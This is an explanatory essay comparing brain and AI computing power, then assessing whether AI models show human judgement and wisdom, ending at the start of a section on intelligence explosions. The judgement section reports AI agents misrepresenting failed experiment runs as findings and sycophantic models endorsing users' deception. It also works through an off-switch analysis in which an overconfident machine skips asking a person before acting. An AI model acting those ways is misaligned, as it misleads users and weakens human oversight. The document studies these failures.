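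The low rate also makes it hard to explain why the brain needs so many neurons. A realistic model of simple decision-making needs only 2,000, and a fruit fly flies, finds food, courts and fights with fewer than 200,000. The human prefrontal cortex, which helps with planning and decisions, has about 5,000 times as many neurons as a fly, yet people can follow only one train of thought at a time. Much of this capacity may be surplus, in which case a machine could match human thought with far less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Zheng and Meister suspect instead that laboratory tasks are too simple to show what these neurons do. Making a cup of tea involves about 45 brief subtasks, each with its own mix of looking, judging and moving, and they suggest that switching quickly between thousands of such routines may require billions of neurons.

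## Have machines already reached human processing power?

The answer depends on which of at least five comparisons is meant. If a brain's work takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate, then a single chip can do as much arithmetic as a brain, and an hour of that computing costs less than the American hourly minimum wage. On the same estimate, training the largest models has taken as much computing as several hundred lifetimes of human learning, but all the world's AI chips together still match only a small fraction of the world's brains. The fifth comparison is speed of thought, and machines are much faster than people at many tasks.

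### One chip and one brain

A chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. Nvidia rates its H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, which are common in AI. With the 64-bit numbers that scientists use for simulations, the chip runs at less than a tenth of that speed. The 16-bit figure seems fairer for a comparison with the brain, since a synapse's strength carries only a few bits.

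So one H100 at full speed matches Carlsmith's central estimate, which is 100 times his lowest and a hundredth of his highest. Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, is more than twice as fast, but that is a small difference compared with the range of his estimates. Supercomputers have exceeded his highest estimate. Carlsmith noted in 2020 that Japan's Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, could do 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. El Capitan, an American machine, has since exceeded 1.7 × 10¹⁸ on the 64-bit test used for the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers.

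### What a brain's worth of computing costs

In 2020, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s took ten chips at about $10,000 each. We can roughly estimate today's rental price from figures in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, counts chips as "H100-equivalents", based on their peak speed. It estimates that OpenAI had about 400,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Dividing that by the average number of chips gives about $15,000 per H100-equivalent for the year, or just under $2 an hour. Rental prices then rose by about 30% in early 2026, to a little over $2 an hour.

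Energy efficiency is the only respect in which the brain is still far ahead. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while a brain runs on 20 watts. This gap matters less than its size suggests because electricity is cheap. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a kilowatt costs 10 cents an hour. *Brain efficiency much more than you wanted to know*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, also assumes about a kilowatt for each brain-sized AI, and points out that human workers cost 10,000 to 100,000 times more than the raw energy they use.

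The answer depends on the estimate of the brain's processing power. The table includes a much higher estimate from the AI researcher Tim Dettmers, whose *The Brain vs Deep Learning* (2015) puts the minimum at about 10²¹ FLOP/s.

| FLOP/s to do a brain's work | H100s needed | Rent per hour | Power | Brains that all AI chips running at the end of 2025 could match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (Carlsmith, low) | 0.01 | 2 cents | 11 watts | 1.2 to 1.6 billion |
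| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith, central) | 1 | $2 | 1.1 kilowatts | 12 to 16 million |
| 10¹⁷ (Carlsmith, high) | 100 | $200 | 110 kilowatts | 120,000 to 160,000 |
| 10²¹ (Dettmers) | 1 million | $2 million | 1.1 gigawatts | 12 to 16 |

If Dettmers is right, a machine with a human's processing power would need as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces, so nobody would use it to do a person's job.

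### All the chips and all the brains

The last column of the table is based on Epoch AI's estimate that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Installing them takes months, so only 12 to 16 million were running. On Carlsmith's central estimate, those chips provide the equivalent of less than one human brain for every 500 people. Even on his lowest estimate, they have at most a fifth of humanity's combined processing power.

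Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025. Six more years of tripling would multiply it by 729 and close the gap around the end of 2031. But spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output, so tripling every year until then would require either far cheaper chips or a very different economy.

The total is also a poor measure of how much machine thinking goes on. The five best-equipped developers probably had less than half of the running chips, and companies use many of the others for work such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. Dettmers (2026) adds that even an AI agent capable of any task could not do them all at once, so somebody would still have to decide which tasks get the chips.

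### A lifetime of learning

A 32-year-old has lived for about 10⁹ seconds. If their brain runs at the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it has done about 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or about a third as much.

Developers of the largest models no longer publish their training compute, but Epoch AI estimates that it grows four to five times a year, though it has little data on closed models after early 2025. Five years of growth at that rate from GPT-3's figure gives between 3 × 10²⁶ and 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 300 to 900 lifetimes of brain computation. At peak speed, the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could do one lifetime's computation in about ten minutes. Even if the brain does 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, training the largest models has probably used more than a lifetime's computation, but on Dettmers's figure for the brain, it has used less than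 a thousandth of a lifetime's.

Hundreds of lifetimes of training have given these models a breadth of knowledge that no person has, but they need far more examples than people do to learn. By Carlsmith's account, one image-recognition network took about a billion times more computing to train than it uses to classify a picture. Raising a 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times as much brain activity as a year of that engineer's work. Nobody has a settled explanation for the difference. Evolution did some of the brain's learning in advance, and the 10²⁴ figure leaves that out. A network as large as the brain may also ideally need millions of years of learning, which is impossible for an animal that might die at 40.

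The comparison also understates one advantage machines have. Developers pay for a model's training once and can then run as many copies as they have chips for, whereas every new person has to learn from scratch.

### Speed of thought

A fast typist produces about ten characters per second, which is about 10 bits by Zheng and Meister's measure. A chatbot writing 40 words per second, which is fast but not unusual, produces around 200 characters, or about 200 bits by the same measure. The gap is far larger for simple perception. People recognise about ten images per second, while an H100 running at its peak could classify a million per second if each image takes 10⁹ FLOP.

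Much of that comes from handling many images at once, so it measures output more than speed. Still, neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times per second, while a chip's clock ticks more than a billion times. Machines lead most clearly on speed, but speed is the comparison that has least to do with intelligence, since Vinge's dog would gain very little from thinking 1,000 times faster.

### Why "equivalent to the brain" is ill-defined

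Most of these comparisons assume the brain has some number of FLOP/s for machines to match. Carlsmith doubts that "the FLOP/s equivalent to the human brain" has a single meaning. He compares it to asking how many bricks a steel bridge is equivalent to. You could build another bridge from bricks, but the question has no answer until you say what you want to know.

Carlsmith finds four things that people might mean by human processing power. The first is the least computing that could do the brain's tasks by any method. This is a clear idea, but studying a single example, the brain, can't reveal a minimum. Paul Christiano expected that for some tasks the brain's methods are close to the best possible and use most of its resources, in which case the brain's own figure would be near the minimum. The second is the least computing that does the tasks in a brain-like way. This depends on how brain-like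 the method must be, and the answers in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap run from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ for the most plausible levels of detail alone. The third is the least computing for a system that engineers could find and train, which depends on the state of AI research as much as on the brain. The fourth is a looser analogy with ordinary computers, which Carlsmith thinks either reduces to one of the other meanings or raises new problems.

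So "an H100 matches the brain" can only mean that, with the right software, an H100 would probably do enough arithmetic to perform the brain's tasks.

### What FLOP/s leave out

Carlsmith assumes that the machine has ample memory and moves data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy, but real machines often don't. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, storing the strength of every synapse would have taken 10,000 terabytes. He didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every time step. Zheng and Meister allow only 50 terabytes for the brain's synapses. An H100 has a brain's worth of arithmetic but only 80 gigabytes of built-in memory, so even 50 terabytes would fill more than 600 of them.

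Moving the data is harder still. A top chip of 2022 could do about 1,000 low-precision operations in the time it took to fetch one byte from memory. Synapses avoid this problem because they store information and compute with it in the same place. Engineers partly avoid it by using each number they fetch in many computations at once. This helps explain why *Brain efficiency much more than you wanted to know* describes a scenario in which about 1,000 chips run 1,000 agents that share one brain-sized network, rather than one chip running one agent.

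Brains are also sparse, in that most possible connections don't exist and most synapses are silent at any given moment. AI chips are fastest when they multiply full grids of numbers, zeros included. Suppose a brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, each synapse receives one spike per second, and processing each spike takes one FLOP. The useful work is then 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. But a chip that has to include nine absent connections for every real one, and update them all 100 times per second, does 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A network designed for chips would waste less computation, but it would no longer work like a brain.

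Software is by far the largest gap. A laboratory with the right program could probably buy or rent enough hardware to run it. According to the LessWrong essay, the missing piece is "algorithmic knowledge", and people would already be training AGI if they had it.

### Dettmers's case that the estimates are far too low

Dettmers argued that a neuron is closer to a small neural network than to the simple adding machine assumed in older estimates. Dendrites can fire spikes of their own, which amplify signals in neighbouring branches. He therefore modelled each neuron as a convolutional network, the kind used in image recognition. Most of his total comes from the cerebellum, especially its roughly 100 million Purkinje cells, which he took to have about 100,000 synapses and 1,000 dendrites each. He called the result a lower bound because it leaves out the proteins and genes that also process information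 inside the cell.

The best supercomputer of 2013 achieved 5.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on a test of practical performance, so reaching his figure would take 21 doublings. He gave the date as 2037 if computing power doubled about every year, 2053 if it grew at the average pace of the previous 60 years, and 2078 if the slow links between processors limited the growth.

Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Comments on "The Singularity Is Nowhere Near"*, disputed the multiplication behind that total. At each time step, Dettmers in effect budgets an operation for every combination of a synapse, a dendritic branch, one of the synapse's last five moments and one of the branch's last five, even though most synapses aren't on any given branch. Byrnes, who works on AI safety, would add up the effects within each branch and then combine the branches, so that the numbers of synapses and branches are added instead of multiplied.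 He would also keep a running record of the neuron's state instead of going back over 25 pairs of moments, and skip synapses that haven't fired recently. Together these changes make the total about 50,000 times smaller, or roughly 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Byrnes warned readers not to treat that as his own estimate, but it falls within Carlsmith's range.

This objection seems right. Dettmers assumed only about 10 trillion synapses, fewer than Carlsmith did, so his higher total must come from how often he assumed each synapse is active and how much computation he assigned to it. He also assumed that most neurons fire 50 to 1,000 times per second, which by Lennie's figures would take more energy than the whole body uses.

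A more basic problem is that to show AGI is out of reach, Dettmers needs to know the minimum computing power it requires, but modelling the brain gives only an amount that would be enough. He argues that evolution has exhaustively optimised brains for the calories available, so it is "rather naïve" to expect to do much better. But the best design for slow cells with limited energy may not be the best design for silicon.

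Dettmers's dates also look too late. OpenAI's chips alone had a combined speed of about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at the end of 2025, and xAI has been expanding its Colossus 2 site towards 1.4 × 10²¹. These are 16-bit peak speeds, and Dettmers meant a much stricter 64-bit test on a single machine, so he could reply that nobody has reached his threshold yet. Still, raw computing speed passed 10²¹ FLOP/s more than a decade before the earliest of his dates.

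About five years after the original post, Dettmers took a firmer view, writing that AGI would be "physically impossible with classical computers". He expected at most another hundredfold improvement, because engineers can't build parts smaller than atoms, chips can shed only so much heat, and signals can't travel faster than light. Nvidia's leading chips have become about seven times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic since 2020, which is consistent with that limit. Most of the growth in total computing power has come from buying more chips. Dettmers defined AGI strictly, ruling out "silly" mistakes that a competent person wouldn't make, and said he would forecast differently if a system only had to beat people on average.

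Dettmers returned to the theme in a December 2025 post called "Why AGI Will Not Happen". In an extract in OODA Loop's *Why AGI will not happen*, he calls current thinking about AGI "fundamentally flawed" because it neglects the physical side of computing. He later disclosed that an AI model had written more than 95% of the post from his dictation.

### Byrnes's case that a gaming computer could be enough

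In January 2023, Byrnes put the chance at 75% that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run a human-level AGI at human speed. By "human-level" he meant as good at science as John von Neumann. His estimate assumed that researchers had worked out how to build such a system a few years earlier, and he was not forecasting when that would happen.

He began with Carlsmith's mechanistic method but used low-end values: 10¹⁴ synapses, about 0.1 spikes per second and 1 FLOP per spike. He then argued that a programmer who understood the brain's methods could write them directly for a chip without imitating neurons, which might reduce the computation by another factor of 100. He admitted he had no real justification for that factor. He concluded that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is a very cautious upper limit. The RTX 4090 does 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

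For memory, he guessed that about a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge found in a language model. He also guessed that GPT-3, compressed to 100 gigabytes, holds 100 times more of this knowledge than any person. That gives 1 gigabyte for a tenth of the cortex, or 10 gigabytes for all of it. The card can read 10 gigabytes from its memory 100 times per second, which he thought was plenty.

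The memory estimate is the weakest part. It takes for granted that a 2022 language model already stores everything human-level language needs, which is close to assuming the answer. Byrnes himself revised the estimate in 2024 after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He raised the limit to 100 gigabytes and accepted that a brain may need a lot of spare capacity to learn. He kept his 75%, although the card has only 24 gigabytes. His greatest doubt was that researchers might miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and make up for it with more computing power. Companies have largely built AI that way so far, so 75% looks too high, at least for the first few years of AGI.

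### Did ability follow hardware?

Moravec called computer power "the pacing factor for AI", and good evidence supports a version of that claim. As Dettmers notes, sound ideas about neural networks from the 1990s were impractical until graphics chips made them fast enough, and then progress was rapid. But machines did not gain human abilities when hardware reached Moravec's estimate of the brain's processing power, 10¹⁴ operations per second. The leading supercomputer had several times that by 2013, when no program could write a sensible essay. Twelve years later, GPT-5 scored only 57% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test for AGI.

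Kurzweil expected hardware to match the brain by about 2020 and human-level AI to follow about ten years later. His hardware date was about right on Carlsmith's central estimate. He added the ten years to allow for software, and counting synapses can't show whether that allowance is correct.

The date when machines match human processing power is unclear, because Carlsmith's range for the brain spans a factor of 10,000. At the long-run pace of one doubling every 1.8 years, hardware takes about 24 years to cross that range. The comparison does show that a lack of computing power is probably no longer a good reason to rule out AGI. It also means that if somebody found sufficiently efficient software tomorrow, the chips to run a great many copies of it would already be installed.

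## Do machines that match human skill also match human judgement and wisdom?

Machines do not yet match human judgement or wisdom, even where they match human skill, and the gap is widest where nobody can quickly check an answer. In November 2026, an AI model supplied crucial steps in a proof of the best-known unsolved problem in mathematics. That month, Epoch AI published a test of six leading models on tasks from its own office, and none met its standard for employees. Those tasks mostly need ordinary good judgement. Wisdom also includes judgement about which goals are worth having, and there is little evidence that machines have it.

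### A proof that its author can't yet explain

The Riemann hypothesis, dating from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he had worked on it for about six weeks with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He chose which approaches to explore, and Claude proposed and developed arguments.

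Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes what Alpöge and Claude each did. Alpöge started from the work of Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 proved a comparable result in an easier area of mathematics. Stepanov used a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me".

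The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it the next day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the checkers used several independent programs, two of which have been formally proven unable to accept an incorrect argument. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

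So a machine can now out-reason a specialist on one of the hardest problems there is. The proof is weaker evidence about judgement, because a person picked the problem and the line of attack, and Lean provided an exact standard for every step. Lean cannot confirm that the theorem stated in the file is the Riemann hypothesis, so people had to check that. Alpöge also says he isn't yet expert in the parts Claude worked out. He based his account of them on a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense".

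### Freelance projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to testing whether machines can do a job. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The original set had 240 projects, and the median one had taken a professional 11.5 hours. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare each AI result with a paid professional's work. The "automation rate" is the share of projects where the AI's result is at least as good.

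Jones (2025) reported in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* that in October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lowest, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, about sixteen times Manus's score roughly a year earlier.

This is good evidence that machines can produce work a client would pay for. But the client has already decided what to order and written the brief, which is often the part that requires judgement. Most projects still fail, and some of the improvement may come from agents simply finishing the job, since many of the early failures were basic, such as incomplete or malformed files.

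Epoch AI's test leaves more of the thinking to the machine. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first full round, held in October, in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models each received 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model was given about as much background information as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt at each task without human help.

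In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that graders marked the models' work against the points they would expect a member of staff to get right. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They consider this a fail because someone would have to find and fix the mistakes before Epoch could use the work. The score also doesn't mean that 65% of the job is automated, since models may earn the easier points.

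The mistakes show a lack of judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them too little text for their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphics to copy, but put so much information in a chart that readers would struggle to find the point. A new employee might make either mistake, but most would probably wonder why so many results were blank.

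*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met Epoch's employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. This gap suggests that those benchmarks miss something that matters at work. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

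No model passed any task, but this is partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. It had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If testers remove each task once a machine can do it, machines will fail all the tasks that remain. The test also reflects the standards of one small organisation.

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He asked the model to start a business that would need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter telling equipment salespeople which parks and water projects were about to get funding, and read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. That took some judgement, but nobody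 yet knows whether the business will make money.

In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz says he thinks GPT-6.2 Astra has "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom". He reports that it solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. It was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover, yet nobody loved it at Every, a 30-person company that tested it on daily work. But the post also reports that Astra was much better than its rivals at asking permission before acting and at not leaking personal data on health-care and insurance tasks in a test called GDPx. Mowshowitz's verdict is an informed impression, and testing it would require a definition of wisdom.

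### How psychologists define and measure wisdom

Psychologists disagreed for decades about what wisdom is. In *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (2020), the psychologist Igor Grossmann and colleagues surveyed researchers in the field and proposed a "common wisdom model" with two parts. The first is a set of moral aspirations: balancing your interests against other people's, caring about the truth, and feeling part of a shared humanity. The second is "perspectival metacognition". Metacognition means monitoring and regulating your own thinking, and the perspectival kind means recognising the limits of what you know, considering how a situation looks to others, weighing those viewpoints against each other and adapting to the circumstances.

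In this model, wisdom requires both moral aspirations and metacognition. A skilled fraudster may understand a victim's point of view and know the limits of his own knowledge, but he lacks the moral aspirations. Someone with good ideals who never doubts their own plan lacks the metacognition.

The best-known way to measure wisdom comes from Paul Baltes and Ursula Staudinger in Berlin. They asked people to think aloud about a difficult situation, such as a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away. Trained raters scored the answers on a seven-point scale for factual knowledge, knowledge of how to handle such problems, attention to the stage and setting of a person's life, tolerance of different values, and handling of uncertainty. Someone who only says that 15 is too young gets a low score. Someone who also asks whether the girl is dying, has no family or lives in a culture with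 other customs, and admits what they don't know, gets a higher one.

Grossmann and others also ask people about a real conflict in their own lives. They either score people's accounts of the conflict or ask whether they looked for a compromise or considered that they might be wrong. This avoids overrating people who are wise only about strangers' problems. In *Exploring Solomon's Paradox* (2014), Grossmann and Ethan Kross found that people reason more wisely about a friend's relationship troubles than about their own, and that the difference disappears when they view their own problem from a distance.

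On general questionnaires that ask people to rate their own wisdom, a humble person may score lower than a fool. Scoring spoken or written answers avoids this problem, but it assumes that the answers reflect how someone would think and act. That assumption is reasonable for most people, but much less so for a language model, which was probably trained on the scoring guides and can produce humble-sounding text on request.

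### The argument that AI lacks metacognition

*Imagining and Building Wise Machines* (2024), by the psychologist Samuel Johnson with Grossmann, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Melanie Mitchell, and others, argues that many of AI's failures come from a lack of wisdom. Johnson and colleagues define wisdom by its function, which is to deal with "intractable" problems. A problem is intractable if the goal is ambiguous, the odds are unknowable, the situation is new, small changes have large effects, or there are too many possibilities to calculate.

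Johnson and colleagues say that people handle such problems with two layers of strategy. The lower layer consists of rules of thumb and stories about what causes what. These often conflict. For example, "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both good advice, but in different situations. So people also need metacognition to choose between them. They use it to decide when to look for more information or defer to someone who knows more, which strategy suits the situation, and whether the chosen one is working. Johnson and colleagues think AI researchers have worked mostly on the lower layer.

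They expect metacognition to bring four benefits. A system that notices it is in unfamiliar territory can slow down instead of failing. One that monitors its own reasoning can explain it more accurately. Understanding other points of view should make a system better at cooperating, and doubt about its own goals should make it safer. They also see wisdom as an alternative to building one fixed set of human values into a machine, since people disagree about values.

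The diagnosis fits Epoch's results well. A model that mistook blank answers for a discovery failed to monitor its own work, and one that settles for its first attempt isn't regulating its thinking much. But "lack" is now too strong a word, since current models often check their steps, abandon a failing approach and ask for permission. Johnson and colleagues also define wisdom as a way of handling hard problems, which puts much less weight on the moral half of the common model. A machine could therefore have all the metacognition they describe and use it for bad ends.

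### Experiments on machine wisdom

Calibration is the easiest part of wisdom to test. A system is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025), Trent Cash and colleagues compared chatbots with people on questions about American football results, Oscar winners, trivia, university life, and a drawing game in which the player identifies sketches. Each study had between about 100 and 500 human participants. Both people and chatbots were overconfident, and the chatbots' confidence was slightly more accurate overall.

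But the chatbots often failed to learn from their own performance. Before the drawing game, Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches. It averaged fewer than one, but afterwards estimated that it had identified more than 14. People usually lowered their estimates after a bad round. These models are well behind today's, but Epoch's testers saw a similar failure in 2026, when models preferred their own output to better human work.

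When a model says how sure it is, it may only be imitating the way people talk about confidence. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Christopher Ackerman, 2025) therefore tested what models do instead. In one game, a model could answer a question itself or hand it to a teammate. A model with metacognition, the ability to assess its own knowledge, should hand over the questions it would get wrong. Models released since early 2024 did this increasingly well, which shows some real metacognition, though it was coarse and depended on the setting.

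Part of the remaining overconfidence may come from the way developers score models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore maximises its score by always guessing. They suggest subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, where t is a level of confidence stated in the question. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

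p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 75%, a mistake costs three points. A model that is 60% sure then expects to lose 0.6 points by answering, and one that is 90% sure expects to gain 0.6. Developers could therefore train for this kind of humility, provided that somebody knows the right answers.

Moral advice has no answer key, so researchers ask people to rate it instead, and the results look better for machines. Danica Dillion and colleagues found in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025) that Americans rated advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. This shows that a model can write advice that people admire, but not that the advice was good or that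 the model would give it consistently.

Two other experiments suggest that machines that match human skill might not match human judgement. For *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave moral dilemmas to people and to four models from 2024. Unlike the people, most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers reworded the question.

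In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues tested how 11 models responded to people describing their own behaviour. The models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than human advisers did, even when the user mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model. Participants who got a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better.

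Grossmann and Kross's work suggests that an outside adviser is useful in a quarrel because they can see it from a distance. A flattering model lacks that advantage. The result also casts doubt on ratings as a measure of machine wisdom, including those in the comparison with The Ethicist, since people may rate advice highly even when it makes them behave worse.

In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions, showed great skill but poor judgement. The 32 participants worked with the model on two scientific scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare earths, and 27 said they couldn't have finished within the 16 hours allowed without it. But Anthropic's report, quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited research that was only loosely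 relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were.

### Does wisdom come with intelligence?

One view is that machines that match human skill will also match human judgement and wisdom, because a more intelligent system can foresee more of the consequences of an action, understand more people and notice more of its own mistakes. Ackerman's results support this for metacognition, since newer models assessed their own limits more accurately.

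The opposite view is that a machine could have skill without wisdom, because wisdom concerns which goals to pursue. The best-known argument for this is the "orthogonality thesis" in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A machine might understand human morality better than any philosopher and still have no reason to act on it. The thesis concerns whether such a machine is possible, not how likely it is. Developers train models on human writing and preferences, which at least gives the models a good knowledge of what people value.

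Studies of people give the second view some support. Grossmann and colleagues found in *Reasoning about social conflicts improves into old age* (2010) that older Americans were more likely than younger ones to consider multiple perspectives, look for compromise and recognise the limits of knowledge, even though the ability to solve new puzzles declines with age. Baltes and Staudinger found that wisdom held steady across adult life instead of rising, but even that differs from the decline in puzzle-solving.

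In *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013), Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak reviewed people's tendency to favour their own side. In one experiment, Americans were readier to ban a dangerous German car from American roads than to let Germany ban an equally dangerous American one. People with higher test scores were about as biased as everyone else. But these findings all concern differences between people, who have bodies, childhoods and a need to get on with others, so they are weak evidence about a machine far outside the human range.

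Whether answers can be checked probably matters more here than intelligence. Developers can train a model on millions of mathematical problems because a program can mark the answers. They can train calibration in a similar way, since forecasts eventually turn out right or wrong. The metacognitive half of wisdom should therefore improve with effort, although more slowly when results take years to arrive. The moral half is harder to train this way because no later event proves that a family was right to keep its farm or that a country was right to accept a compromise, and training on people's approval can produce flattery. Each view therefore seems roughly right about one half of the common model.

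### Could a machine be an AGI without being wise?

On most definitions, a machine could count as an AGI without being wise. None of the ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' test involves choosing good aims. The closest are working out what other people believe and recalling facts without making things up, and a fraudster could do both. Morris and colleagues do want an AGI to know when to ask for help, which covers some of the metacognitive half of wisdom, but they set no standard for its aims. They also define their "Competent" level by comparison with the median skilled adult, who may not be wise.

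OpenAI's definition of AGI includes more judgement than it seems to, because economically valuable work includes that of doctors, judges and managers, who all need judgement. But a machine only has to outperform people at "most" such work, so it could qualify while failing at the jobs where bad judgement does the most harm. Good's intelligence explosion requires skill at designing machines and judgement about research, but not good goals. The evidence of machines' ability in this area is still unimpressive. In Owen and Bye's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the best method that recent models invented achieved 15% of the gain from a human one.

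### What this means for steering a fast transition

If machines did research much faster than people could follow, people would depend on the machines' own accounts of what they had found, how sure they were and what might go wrong. The Riemann proof is a mild example. Its author relied on a summary he could not fully judge, but Lean made that safe. No equivalent of Lean exists for checking claims that a new AI system is safe to release or that an economic policy will work. A faulty experiment like GPT-6 Astra's would mislead people far more if nobody had time to look at the blank answers.

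Poor calibration also makes a machine less likely to ask a person before acting. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed why in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose a machine estimates that its plan has an 80% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 20% chance of doing 20 units of harm. If it acts without asking, the expected benefit is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it first asks a person who will recognise a bad plan and stop it, the expected benefit is 0.8 × 10 = 8. A machine whose goal is to do good should therefore ask first.

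Now suppose the same machine wrongly assigns the plan a 99% chance of being good. It calculates a benefit of 9.7 from acting at once and 9.9 from asking first. If the delay from asking loses even half a unit, the machine won't ask, although asking would in fact still be worth four units. During a rapid transition, that loss would grow because each hour spent waiting for a person would delay much more work.

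The calculation depends on two assumptions. The machine's goals have to match the person's, which is the moral half of wisdom, and the person has to be able to tell a good plan from a bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine has less reason to defer to a person who makes mistakes. People will make more mistakes as plans become harder to understand, so even a well-calibrated machine would have less reason to defer to them.

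## Would AGI lead to an intelligence explosion?

AGI would probably speed up AI research greatly, but it would cause an intelligence explosion only if gains in machine ability kept producing further gains at least as large. Nobody has shown that they would. I. J. Good thought the explosion was certain, but his reasoning has a gap that later writers have only partly filled.

### Good's argument, step by step

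Good had described the explosion before his famous 1965 paper. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture that IBM published, Good (1959) imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that was good enough for people to set it to design a better one. An "explosion" would then "clearly occur". He expected it to come suddenly, because he thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to that critical point. He was wrong about when machines would become useful, since AI already does a great deal of useful work and no explosion has occurred.

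The 1965 version of Good's argument has five steps once the missing ones are filled in:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it could design a machine more intelligent than itself.
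5. That machine would be a better designer still, and so on, until machines left human intelligence far behind.

Good asserted the fourth step without giving a reason, and the philosopher Chalmers (2010) supplied one in *The Singularity*. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the repetition in the fifth step is only implicit in what Good wrote.

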